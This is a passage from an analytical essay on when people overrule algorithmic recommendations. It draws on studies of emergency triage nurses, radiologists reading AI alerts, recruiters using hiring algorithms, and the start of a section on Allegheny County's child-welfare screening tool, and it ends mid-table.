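Triage means sorting patients by how urgently they need care. In many American emergency departments, a nurse does this soon after a patient arrives, using the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5. The level affects when and where in the department the patient sees a doctor. Hospitals also triage scans. Radiologists read them from a queue, and software can move a scan to the top if it detects signs of a blood clot.

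Nurses under-triage a patient when they rank the patient too low, which can leave someone with a heart attack waiting behind people with sprained ankles. They over-triage when they rank a patient too high, which can give someone with a sprained ankle a bed that a sicker person needs. In a study of more than 5 million visits to 21 hospitals, nurses over-triaged 28.9 percent of patients and under-triaged 3.3 percent (reported by Brooks in *Ongoing Education, Outcomes-Focused Reviews Remain Key to Lasting Gains in Triage Accuracy*).

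At those rates, over-triage does more harm in total unless under-triaging a patient does at least about nine times as much harm as over-triaging one. Most clinicians would agree that under-triage is worse, but it is hard to say by how much. Dana Sax, the emergency physician who led the study, told Brooks that researchers still do not know how these mistakes affect patients.

### Different limits for raising and lowering urgency

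Suppose a hospital decides that one case of under-triage is as bad as ten cases of over-triage, and that its recommender labels each patient "urgent" or "not urgent". A nurse can override the label upward, to "urgent", or downward, to "not urgent". If she raises 11 patients and only one of them needed it, she has prevented one case of under-triage and caused ten of over-triage, so the benefit equals the harm. Upward overrides are therefore worthwhile if more than about 9 percent of them are correct. For downward overrides the threshold is about 91 percent, because one mistake cancels the benefit of ten correct decisions.

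A single cap on all overrides would either block many useful upward overrides or permit too many dangerous downward ones. The hospital would do better to set a low cap on downward overrides and allow many more upward ones. It also has more reason to investigate a nurse who never raises a patient's priority than one who never lowers it.

The ten-to-one ratio will not hold all day, however. In a half-empty department, over-triage does little harm, because nobody is waiting for the bed. When the department is full, a nurse who moves one patient up the queue delays everyone that patient overtakes, some of whom may be sicker.

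Guidance for triage nurses at Southern Health, a Canadian health region, sets a one-sided limit of this kind. If a patient's own pain score does not match what nurses observe, they may lower the urgency by at most one level. If they suspect a threat to life or limb, they may raise it as far as they think appropriate, for instance from level 4 to level 2. They must document their reasons in both cases.

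Many American hospitals use a symmetrical limit instead. Jeremiah Hinson of Johns Hopkins University, who works on an AI triage tool used there and elsewhere, told Brooks that most hospitals with the tool let nurses change the recommended level by at most one, up or down. This prevents large mistakes in both directions, but a nurse who recognises a stroke in a patient whom the tool placed at level 4 could only move him to level 3. Unless the hospital has another way to get that patient seen, the Canadian rule is safer.

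### When nurses correct the computer

Emergency departments are a better place than courts to study whether overrides help, because a hospital usually learns whether a patient needed intensive care, regardless of the triage level the nurse assigned. This reduces the selective-labels problem but does not eliminate it, because prompt treatment can prevent the outcome that would have shown the nurse was right.

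The evidence is more favourable to nurses than to most of the judges and detention staff in earlier sections. In a study of 229,744 adults at an emergency department, summarised in Physician's Weekly, software calculated each patient's level on a five-level Canadian scale. Nurses overrode 19,566 of those levels, or 8.5 percent, mostly upward. Among patients whose level changed, those whom nurses placed in the two least urgent levels were less likely to die, be admitted or need an intensive-care consultation than those whom the software had placed there. In the two most urgent levels, these outcomes were at least as common under the nurses' ratings as under the software's.

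*Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma*, a study of injured children in Taiwan, also found that triage levels better predicted hospitalisation, emergency surgery, medical costs and length of stay in the emergency department after nurses changed them. By contrast, overrides by staff in Ohio's juvenile justice system had made predictions less accurate.

Part of this success may be circular. If a nurse raises a patient to level 2, the doctor may take the case more seriously and be more willing to admit him, which would make the override look correct. Sax mentioned studies suggesting that over-triage influences later clinicians in this way. This influence is less likely to explain a difference in deaths.

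Both systems were also fairly easy for the nurses to outperform, since they applied a standard scale rather than a model trained on past patients. Some overrides of such scales only correct known faults. Southern Health tells its nurses that 37.5°C can count as a fever in an elderly patient with a possible infection, but its software does not flag that temperature, so nurses have to override it. The software also lacked complaint categories that had been part of the Canadian scale since 2016. A high override rate for elderly patients with infections would be a reason to update the software, and a cap on overrides would only discourage nurses from working around its faults.

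Nurses may have less to add to a stronger model. epocrates' *AI triage tool lightens clinical load with early admission predictions* (2025) summarises a study at six emergency departments in the Mount Sinai Health System. During triage, nurses predicted whether each patient would be admitted, and researchers compared their predictions with those of a model trained on 1.8 million earlier visits. Over 46,912 visits, the nurses were right 81.6 percent of the time and the model 85.4 percent. Combining the two sets of predictions was no better than using the model alone, so the nurses apparently had little useful information about who would be admitted that the model lacked.

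Admission is an imperfect measure of urgency, though. Someone with a dislocated shoulder may need help quickly and still go home the same evening. The Mount Sinai study tested a different decision, so its result doesn't justify forbidding overrides of urgency levels.

### An AI tool in three emergency departments

R. Andrew Taylor, Scott Levin and colleagues studied what happened when nurses saw an AI's suggested level during ordinary work. Three emergency departments in the north-eastern United States introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, explain how it works. From age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, means of arrival and existing medical problems, the tool estimates three risks:

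- critical care, meaning death in hospital or admission to intensive care
- emergency surgery within 12 hours of leaving the emergency department
- admission to hospital

If either of the first two risks exceeds a threshold, the tool recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it recommends level 3, 4 or 5 based on the risk of admission. The nurse sees the recommendation with a short explanation and then assigns a level, which may differ.

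The researchers compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 23.9 to 35.4 percent, while the share at level 3 fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent. The median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. According to Jikguard's *What if AI ran ER triage?* (2025), a reposted press article about the original study, nurses also identified more of the patients who later needed critical care. High-acuity patients reached critical care more than two hours sooner.

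So the departments seem to have reduced over-triage without missing more emergencies. The evidence is weaker than a randomised trial's, because other things may have changed between the two periods. The study also did not establish whether faster care left patients healthier. Levin works for the diagnostics company Danaher, and some of his co-authors work for Danaher or Radiometer, another diagnostics company.

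The most useful result for setting limits is that nurses with high agreement rates generally performed better than the AI would have alone, while nurses with low agreement rates always performed worse. But in the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, judges' override rates had no significant relationship with their performance.

Taylor and colleagues point out that the high-agreement nurses may have been better clinicians, so we can't conclude that nurses improve by agreeing more. Better nurses could agree with the AI more often even if nobody looked at its answers. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are two possible answers and the AI is right 80 percent of the time. A nurse who is right 90 percent of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, will agree with it in 74 percent of cases. A nurse who is right 60 percent of the time will agree in 56 percent. The better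 nurse agrees more often because both she and the AI are usually right.

A hospital could therefore use a high override rate to choose which nurses' cases to review, but ordering those nurses to override less would be a poor remedy. Pressing the high-agreement nurses to always agree would also worsen their decisions, since that group did better than the AI alone. Hinson says nurses rarely find out what happened to their patients, and he suggests telling them, for example, that someone they placed at level 4 soon went to intensive care.

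Hospitals also have a financial interest in the direction of overrides. Levin and colleagues report that the three departments handled 9.6 percent more visits after introducing the tool, and revenue rose by $15.4 million. A manager who sees those figures may regard upward overrides as a cost, as an insurer may when its staff extend a patient's stay beyond a model's forecast.

### Radiologists and blood clots in the lungs

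Hospitals have measured disagreement over scans for longer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) covers 117,063 scans for pulmonary embolism (a blood clot that blocks arteries in the lungs) at a large academic health system. The AI labels each scan as showing a clot or not. If it detects one, the scan moves to the top of the queue with an orange alert and a picture of the suspicious area.

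Radiologists rejected 16 percent of the AI's positive results and 3 percent of its negative ones. This looks backwards at first, because rejecting a positive result risks missing a clot, which is the worse mistake. More than 30 percent of people with an untreated clot die, compared with fewer than 10 percent of those who are treated.

Most patients scanned have no clot, which explains the difference. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite average figures for AI tools of this kind: they detect 88 percent of clots and correctly clear 86 percent of patients without one. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients have a clot. The AI flags 132 of them and 119 patients without one, so 47 percent of its positive results are wrong. It clears the other 749 patients, of whom 18, or 2.4 percent, do have a clot. A perfect radiologist would therefore override positive results at about 20 times the rate of negative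 ones.

On those assumptions, a 16 percent rejection rate for positive results would be far too low. But if the hospital's tool correctly clears 97 percent of patients without a clot, about 16 percent of its positive results are wrong, and the observed rate could be right. A small difference in the tool's accuracy therefore greatly changes the right override rate.

Radiologists also rejected fewer of the AI's positive results over time, from 30 percent in the first year to 12 percent in the second. Under a band of 5 to 15 percent, the hospital would have investigated the first year and been satisfied with the second. Yet radiologists may have checked carefully at first and then stopped. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues say the fall could reflect learning, as radiologists found out how often the flags were right, or automation bias. The average radiologist also went from 5.3 of these scans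 a month to 10.4, which might have led them to check less. Patients' death rates stayed roughly the same, which is some reassurance, though they might not have reflected a modest rise in missed clots.

The software also recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over its alerts, a rough measure of attention. Radiologists who did this for 8 percent of alerts agreed with 81 percent of positive results, as did those who did it for 45 percent. Those in between, at 26 percent, agreed with 91 percent. The first two groups therefore seem to have overridden the AI equally often for different reasons, one because it largely ignored the AI and the other because it examined the findings closely. A hospital that keeps such records can at least see which radiologists override alerts they have barely looked at.

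Of 35,896 patients, 1,375 had another scan within 30 days, which offered a partial check on the first readings. When the radiologist had originally diagnosed a clot and the AI had not, both reported no clot on 54 percent of the later scans. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or treatment may have dissolved the clot. The patients who returned were few and probably unlike the rest, so the hospital could not use them to calculate override precision.

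### A second look in German breast screening

In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammograms. If either finds something suspicious, they hold a consensus conference with a head radiologist to decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women screened in this programme at 12 sites.

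The AI in PRAIM tagged the scans it rated least suspicious as "normal" before anyone read them. For the scans it rated most suspicious, the radiologist first did a reading without AI help. If she judged the scan unsuspicious, an alert then marked the suspicious area and prompted her to look again. She could change her assessment or reject the alert.

Unlike most workplaces, the programme therefore had a record of what radiologists thought before they saw an alert. In the AI group of 260,739 women, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough for an alert. No alert appeared in 1,726 of those cases. In the other 2,233, the radiologist had judged the scan normal and then saw an alert. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, or 48 percent.

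Those second looks led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, about an eighth of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but another radiologist also read every scan and might have caught some of them. Of the 204 cancers, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become dangerous, so some of those women may have had treatment they did not need.

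Radiologists also disagreed with the AI in the other direction, by finding something suspicious in scans it had tagged normal.

| | Scans tagged "normal" | Scans with a second-look alert |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the AI group | 154,891 | 2,233 |
| Judged suspicious by a radiologist | 8,032 sent to a conference | 1,077 alerts accepted |
| Women recalled | 1,905 | 541 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 204 |
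| Recalls for each cancer found | 95 | 2.7 |

Recalls of women with a "normal" tag were overrides of the AI, although some may have begun with a radiologist who had not used the AI viewer. Radiologists overrode 1.2 percent of normal tags, and only 1 percent of those overrides found cancer. The overrides were worthwhile if missing one cancer is more than 94 times as bad as recalling one healthy woman. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody read the normal-tagged scans, the programme would recall 15 percent fewer women and find 16.7 percent more cancers than it would without AI, compared with 17.6 percent more cancers under the system they tested.

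When the study appeared, nobody knew whether radiologists had been right to reject the other 1,156 alerts. Women whose alerts they rejected did not necessarily have further tests, and a missed cancer may take years to become apparent. If 3 percent of those women had cancer, the radiologists were right 97 percent of the time but still missed about 35 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues planned to investigate this with two to three years of follow-up.

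A programme could reduce the risk sooner by sending every rejected alert to a consensus conference, so that no radiologist could dismiss one alone. This would have added 1,156 conferences to the 32,341 held in the AI group, an increase of less than 4 percent. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a similar approach in an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD. The AI acted as a third reader, and scans with a high enough score went to a conference even if neither radiologist had selected them.

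PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each scan, and some used it mainly for scans already tagged normal. The researchers adjusted for this, but a randomised trial is more convincing. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to ordinary reading by two radiologists, and followed them for two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports that screening with AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent without it. In both groups, 98.5 percent of healthy women were correctly cleared.

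The trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a woman has been cleared and before her next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's criterion for showing that AI-supported screening was not appreciably worse.

In the MASAI trial, the AI's risk score determined whether one radiologist or two read a scan, which reduced the reading workload by 44 percent, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. When the AI gave a cancer a low score, usually only one radiologist could disagree. The results suggest that this did no harm overall, perhaps because radiologists had more help with the scans that needed attention. A programme that adopts the method should expect fewer overrides of low scores because fewer people read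 those scans.

### Alert fatigue

Doctors who see too many irrelevant drug-safety alerts can start dismissing important ones too, a problem known as alert fatigue. In the study tabulated by Poly and colleagues, doctors overrode about 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of kidney-function alerts, but reviewers judged 92 percent of the allergy overrides appropriate and only 12 percent of the kidney ones. If those shares hold for all the overrides, doctors rightly dismissed 71 of every 100 allergy alerts, and a 50 percent cap on overrides would have made them follow at least 21 of those bad warnings. They wrongly dismissed about 69 of every 100 kidney alerts, a serious failure that could not be seen from the override rate because it was almost the same for both types of alert.

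The number of alerts probably matters as well as their quality. About 9 percent of the second-look alerts in PRAIM led to a cancer diagnosis, which is not much higher than the 7 percent of drug alerts that reviewers found clinically relevant in the hospital study described earlier. Yet radiologists accepted nearly half of the second-look alerts. The average radiologist in PRAIM saw about one of these a month, whereas the hospital's prescribing system produced roughly one alert for every ten medication orders. The comparison is rough, because reviewers judged the drug alerts by a different standard and had chosen drugs with suspect alerts. But it suggests that a hospital with a high override rate should first try removing its least useful alerts.

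### How doctors combine an AI's estimate with their own

Even a doctor who takes all of an AI's predictions seriously can use them badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes saw only the X-ray, and sometimes also saw the AI's estimated probability of each condition, the patient's clinical history, or both. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers judged the answers against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

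The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the participating radiologists, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their estimates moved towards the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was very confident and reduced it when the AI was uncertain. Seeing the clinical history did improve diagnoses, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI, trained only on X-rays, lacked.

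Agarwal and colleagues identify two mistakes that radiologists made. They gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own judgement, which the researchers call automation neglect. The radiologists also treated the prediction and their own judgement as independent evidence, although both came largely from the same image.

An invented case shows the harm the second mistake can do. One in ten patients has a certain condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A radiologist sees a shadow that is six times as common in people who have it, which raises the odds to 6 to 9, or a probability of 40 percent. The AI has detected the same shadow and also reports 40 percent, so she has learned nothing new and should stay at 40 percent. If she counts the AI's report as fresh evidence, she multiplies the odds by six again and gets 36 to 9, or 80 percent. If she gives the report only half its weight,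 she still reaches 62 percent. If her rule is to diagnose the condition above 50 percent, either error changes a correct decision not to diagnose into an incorrect one.

In the researchers' model, giving the AI too little weight cannot by itself make its advice harmful, because a doctor who underweights good advice still gains something from it. The harm comes from double counting, which neither an upper nor a lower limit on overrides addresses. In the example, the radiologist and the AI agreed throughout, so the hospital had no overrides to count.

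These findings seem to conflict with the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists followed wrong suggestions far too readily. This may be because Dratsch's participants received a definite rating, while Agarwal's received probabilities, which are easier to discount. Familiarity may matter too, since the radiologists who read lung scans rejected far fewer positive results after a year with the AI, and people who use a system only in an experiment don't get that much experience with it. The AI in Agarwal's experiment also used an algorithm published in 2019, so a newer system might deserve more weight than the participants were inclined to give.

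Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should usually assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI instead of having the radiologist decide with the AI's help. The AI's prediction would determine who gets the case. Most patients' cases would then involve no overrides, because either the AI would decide without human review or the radiologist would decide without seeing the AI's answer.

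## Hiring: managers and recruiters who overrule the ranking

An employer almost never learns how a rejected applicant would have done, a problem known as selective labels. A hospital that wrongly sends a patient home, by contrast, may see him again the next day. Jobs are also limited, so an override usually means passing over a higher-ranked applicant for a lower-ranked one.

### Exceptions to a colour-coded test

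Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for the same kind of low-skilled service job. They could not name the job but compared it to data entry, marking standardised tests or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their computer skills, personality and likely behaviour at work. An algorithm rated 48 percent of applicants green (high potential), 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers saw the colours but could hire anyone they liked.

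The firms badly wanted workers who would stay. Among workers who had left by the end of the study, the median stay was 99 days, including several weeks of training. The firms introduced the test at different sites on different dates, so the researchers could compare people hired with and without it, using data on nearly 266,000 hires. Testing lengthened job tenure by just over 25 percent in the full analysis, and by about 14 percent among only the workers who had already left.

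To measure how often managers overruled the test, Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception each time a manager hired a lower-rated applicant over a higher-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose 5 green, 3 yellow and 2 red applicants, in descending order of rating, compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has made 4 exceptions, because she hired the yellow over the four remaining greens. If she had hired both reds over the other eight applicants, she would have made 16. Her exception rate is therefore 4 out of 16, or 25 percent, although one of her two hires went against the test.

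The average exception rate was 22 percent, across nearly 3,700 groups of applicants. This can't be compared with the prison standard of 5 to 15 percent, because the denominators are so different. A more useful comparison is with a manager who ignores the colours and hires at random. If she hired 19 percent of applicants, the average rate, from a group with the usual mix of colours, her exception rate would be about 32 percent. The average manager's rate was closer to that than to zero, the rate for a manager who follows the test completely.

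However, some of the exceptions were not real. The data did not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The main results held when the researchers kept only groups with at least as many green applicants as hires, where such false exceptions were less likely.

### Why more exceptions should have meant better hires

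A manager might hire a yellow applicant over a green one because the interview revealed something the questionnaire missed. If managers made exceptions only for reasons like this, those who made more exceptions would be better informed, and their hires should stay in the job longer than those of colleagues with similar applicants.

When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher (about 10 percentage points), the people that manager hired stayed in the job for about 6 percent less time. A firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions would keep its workers about 15 percent longer than one whose managers were all at the 90th. Hoffman and colleagues infer that managers often made exceptions because they were biased or mistaken. Some managers may also have had useful private information, but not enough to make up for the bad exceptions.

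The managers might still have been right if the green applicants they passed over were unusually weak. To test this, the researchers looked at people whom a manager passed over one month and the firm hired in a later month. These greens stayed 4 percent longer than the yellows hired ahead of them, but that estimate is too imprecise to mean much. The evidence was stronger for red hires. Greens who were passed over for reds and hired later stayed about 14 percent longer than those reds, and yellows stayed about 12 percent longer. Such evidence on passed-over applicants is rare, but it covers only those who were still interested and whom the firm eventually wanted, so nobody knows how the rest would have done.

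In the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, a judge's override rate did not predict the judge's skill. Here a higher exception rate did go with shorter tenure, but the exceptions themselves probably explain less than half of the difference. Green workers stayed only about 11 percent longer than yellow ones. In a typical group with 49 hires, a manager would have to replace about nine greens with yellows to raise her exception rate by 10 points, and that would shorten average tenure by only about 2 percent, or about 3 percent if she replaced them with reds. Managers who made many exceptions therefore probably also chose badly among applicants of the same colour, which a cap on exceptions would not fix.

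A manager's average is also a poor guide to any single exception. Suppose a manager makes 20 exceptions. Eight of the people she hires stay 60 days longer than the passed-over applicant would have, and 12 stay 60 days less. Her exceptions lose the firm 240 days of work overall. Banning them would help, but the firm would also lose the 480 days gained from the good ones. If she had telephoned the former employers of only those eight, the firm would do better to require a phone call before each exception.

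Hoffman and colleagues suggest limiting exceptions, particularly for managers who make many. They also suggest giving managers more feedback on their hires or tying managers' pay to the results. They warn that limits could demoralise managers and would harm those who have valuable information.

### Beyond tenure and low-skilled work

In the six firms that recorded output per hour, covering 62,427 workers, managers who made more exceptions did not hire faster workers. Greater speed might have been a reasonable ground for accepting people who would leave sooner. The estimated effect on output was slightly negative and precise enough to rule out any sizeable gain. But green, yellow and red workers also produced about the same amount per hour. The test predicted who would stay, so a firm that cared only about speed would have had little reason to enforce it.

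These workers also did simple tasks alone, and the managers who hired them generally did not supervise them afterwards. Interviewers may learn more useful information about candidates when the job involves teamwork or complex problems. Hoffman and colleagues cite research in which human reviewers of scientific proposals picked up information about quality that was missing from CVs and other measurable data.

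Cowgill (2020), in *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms*, tested résumé screening for software engineering jobs at a large company. The company had trained an algorithm to predict which applicants would pass its interviews. In the experiment, the algorithm overruled experienced human screeners in randomly chosen cases, so the company interviewed some people whom its screeners would have rejected. The company could therefore see how those people did, which employers usually can't do for applicants they reject. The interviewers did not know whether the algorithm or a screener had chosen each candidate.

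Candidates chosen only by the algorithm were 14 percent more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than those chosen by both the algorithm and the screeners. They were also 18 percent more likely to accept an offer and, once hired, were 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more productive. Many lacked a referral, previous experience or a degree from an elite college. Cowgill found no group of applicants for whom the screeners' judgement was better than the algorithm's. When the screeners learned the algorithm's decision, they deferred to it.

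At this company, an override rate near zero would probably have been right for deciding whom to interview. The screeners had only the résumés, which the algorithm also used, so they had little chance to learn anything it lacked. Interviewers did have that chance, and the experiment left the hiring decision to people. The results also come from a single job opening in one location.

### Inconsistent screeners and what an algorithm can learn

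In Cowgill's model, an algorithm trained on the decisions of biased screeners can be less biased than they were because the screeners are inconsistent. Suppose screeners prefer graduates of elite colleges. If they never interview anyone else, the company has no evidence that other graduates can pass, and an algorithm trained on its records will copy the preference. But if a few screeners happen to be in a generous mood and interview 50 graduates of other colleges, 30 of whom pass, the algorithm can learn that the preference was a mistake.

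This doesn't always work. If interviewers mark down the same people screeners avoid, the records will understate how good those people are. If the marking is biased beyond a certain level, no amount of inconsistency in the screening will correct the algorithm.

Overrides can supply the same kind of evidence about people the recommender would reject. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020) describe the trade-off between choosing from groups with a proven record and trying people from under-represented groups to learn how good they are. When there is little evidence about an applicant, their screening algorithm gives credit for how good that person might be. A firm could also interview a small random sample of low-ranked applicants, much as a bank can test its refusals. It would learn more from them than from exceptions that managers choose for possibly biased reasons.

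### A more accurate AI and less attentive recruiters

When a recommender improves, the people checking it have less reason to work hard. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether this leads to worse decisions. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, with a bonus for accuracy, and told them to consider only mathematical ability. He knew the right answers because he built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths skills. Some recruiters worked without AI. The others used one of three versions, and he told them roughly how accurate theirs was.

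The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. The figures are adjusted for differences between the recruiters. The score combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence and runs from 1 (confidently wrong) to 10 (confidently right).

| | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
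| No AI | 20 | 72% | 7.1 |
| AI right in about 75% of cases | 30 | 75% | 7.4 |
| AI right in about 85% of cases | 19 | 74% | 7.2 |
| AI right in over 99% of cases | 19 | 85% | 7.8 |

Recruiters with the weaker AI clearly paid more attention, spending about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85 percent version. It is less certain that they also made better decisions, because the one-point difference in correct decisions could easily be chance and the difference in confidence-weighted scores was only borderline significant.

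Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same figures. Recruiters with the 85 percent AI were right only 74 percent of the time, so they would have done much better by accepting all its recommendations. Their overrides must have rejected more correct advice than incorrect advice. He also points out that the descriptions of the two versions differed in more than the percentages. The better version had made "a few mistakes" and the company was "very pleased" with it, while the weaker one had made "some mistakes" and the company was "pleased". This wording alone might have made recruiters relax. He doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but is more hopeful about the difference in time and effort.

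The study's override figures are hard to interpret. Recruiters followed the AI that was 85 percent accurate in 74 percent of cases, and the one that was 75 percent accurate in 53 percent. If "followed" means that the recruiter and the AI gave the same yes-or-no answer, recruiters with the less accurate AI must have caught about 95 percent of its mistakes, which is implausible for people who were right 72 percent of the time on their own. The time and accuracy figures are safer to rely on.

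Dell'Acqua concludes that a firm may sometimes get better results from a less accurate AI. For a simple prediction task like this one, his figures support using the 85 percent version without human review. His concern matters more when recruiters could add something by paying attention, for example by phoning a referee. A firm that installs a better model in such a setting can record how long recruiters spend on each file, to help show whether any fall in overrides is because the model makes fewer mistakes or because recruiters check less.

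### AI interviews with a human decision

A firm can also have the AI gather information and leave the judgement to people. In Jabarian and Henkel (2025), *Voice AI in Firms*, a recruitment firm randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between them. Human recruiters then evaluated each applicant's interview and standardised test and decided whom to hire. ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025) reports that the jobs were entry-level customer service posts in the Philippines.

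AI interviews increased job offers by 12 percent, the number of people who started work by 18 percent, and the number still there after 30 days by 17 percent, although professional recruiters had predicted otherwise. But technical faults disrupted about 7 percent of the AI interviews, and recruiters took roughly twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

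The AI in this experiment conducted the interviews but did not recommend a decision, so the experiment cannot show whether recruiters are right to depart from an AI's advice. It does suggest that people can make good use of an AI in hiring without a recommendation to accept or reject. Without recommendations, the firm has no override rate to monitor and has to judge recruiters by how their hires turn out.

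### Passing on the recommender's bias

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist candidates for various jobs, choosing three of five men each time. Four of the men had similarly good résumés. Two of these were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth man was unqualified. Most participants made their first shortlist without AI advice and later ones with AI recommendations that the researchers had designed to be neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. The analysis covers 1,526 shortlists.

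For high-status jobs, participants without AI advice chose mostly white candidates 49 percent of the time. This rose to 90 percent when the AI recommended only white candidates and fell to 9 percent when it recommended only non-white candidates. When the AI had a moderate bias modelled on real language models, it favoured white candidates 74 percent of the time, and participants did so 75 percent of the time. Under some conditions, even participants who considered the recommendations poor shifted towards them.

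These figures probably overstate what would happen with candidates who clearly differed in quality. Participants had to pick three of four similar people, so they had to favour one group, and a slight nudge could decide which. They also had only four minutes and were not chosen for their experience in recruitment. But employers often choose between similar candidates in a hurry.

The experiment shows that override precision can miss bias. Since the candidates were about equally qualified, no single recommendation was clearly wrong, and a reviewer who checked the shortlists one at a time might have approved them all. The bias appears only when someone counts whom the AI favours across many decisions. An employer with a low override rate and no errors in a sample of files could still be following severely biased recommendations.

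Real hiring systems can have such biases. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, analysed about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. The employers all used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms judged applicants by how they played online games. American regulators look for possible discrimination with a "four-fifths rule", which treats a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below 80 percent of the most-selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. About 26 percent of Black applicants' applications and 15 percent of Asian applicants' applications went to positions where the algorithm failed this test for their group. When the researchers pooled all the positions, the disparities no longer crossed the threshold.

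Suppose 1,000 white and 1,000 Black people apply for a position, and the algorithm recommends 600 of the white applicants and 420 of the Black applicants, so the Black selection rate is 70 percent of the white rate. Recruiters, without regard to race, reject 5 percent of the applicants it recommends and advance 5 percent of the rest. This override rate is within the prison standard, but recruiters now advance 590 white and 428 Black applicants, which raises the ratio only to 73 percent. To detect the disparity, the employer has to compare selection rates by group for each position, before and after review. Fixing the algorithm would then be better than telling recruiters to make more exceptions for one group, which could itself be discrimination.

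People may not review the rejections. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) cites a survey in which 80 percent of organisations using AI hiring tools said they did not reject applicants without human review. But Bommasani and colleagues say that hiring managers were unlikely to consider the 42 percent of applications that pymetrics did not recommend, because each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications. In earlier research they cite on smaller pools, employers shortlisted between 18 and 31 percent of applicants ranked in the bottom half. The same applicant can also be rejected unread by several employers. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none, which is more than chance would predict.

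An employer can report a respectable override rate even if its recruiters never read the applications the algorithm didn't recommend. If the algorithm recommends 1,400 of 2,400 applicants and recruiters judge 140 of those unsuitable, the override rate is 10 percent of the applications they read, or about 6 percent of the total. But every override rejected someone the algorithm had recommended, and nobody checked whether any of the other 1,000 applicants deserved an interview.

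## Child-abuse hotlines: overrides when the score was wrong

Call workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide whether to send an investigator to a family reported for possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, the county has given them a risk score from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. They consider every report, even those with low scores, whereas recruiters may never open an application that an algorithm ranked low.

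The tool uses two models, which draw on county records about the children and adults in a report, including earlier welfare cases, criminal history and behavioural health. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home, and the other whether someone will report the child again. Each model gives every child in the report a score from 1 to 20, and the worker sees only the highest of these scores.

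If a child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory screen-in". Despite the name, a worker can still decide not to investigate if a supervisor approves. Workers don't need approval to investigate a family with a low score, presumably because overlooking a child in danger is worse than visiting a family that didn't need it. The tool recommends nothing below the threshold, so an override rate makes sense only for the labelled reports.

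### A fault that changed the scores

For a time, some scores were wrong. Database queries returned zero for facts that were on file, so a child with several earlier reports might appear to have none. Other scores were wrong because details changed after the call, such as which adult was the suspected abuser.

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the score that the tool should have shown for each report, and compared workers' decisions with both that score and the one shown. The fault accidentally created a test like those in which an organisation plants errors to see whether reviewers catch them, which would have been unethical to do on purpose with real children. The study covers 11,802 reports and leaves out those where workers had no choice, such as allegations of sexual abuse, which the county must always investigate.

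Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but even a small error could add or remove the mandatory label.

| What the worker saw | What the tool should have shown | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory label | Label or no label (all cases) | 66% |
| Mandatory label | No label | 57% |
| Score of 11 to 15 | A higher score | almost 60% |
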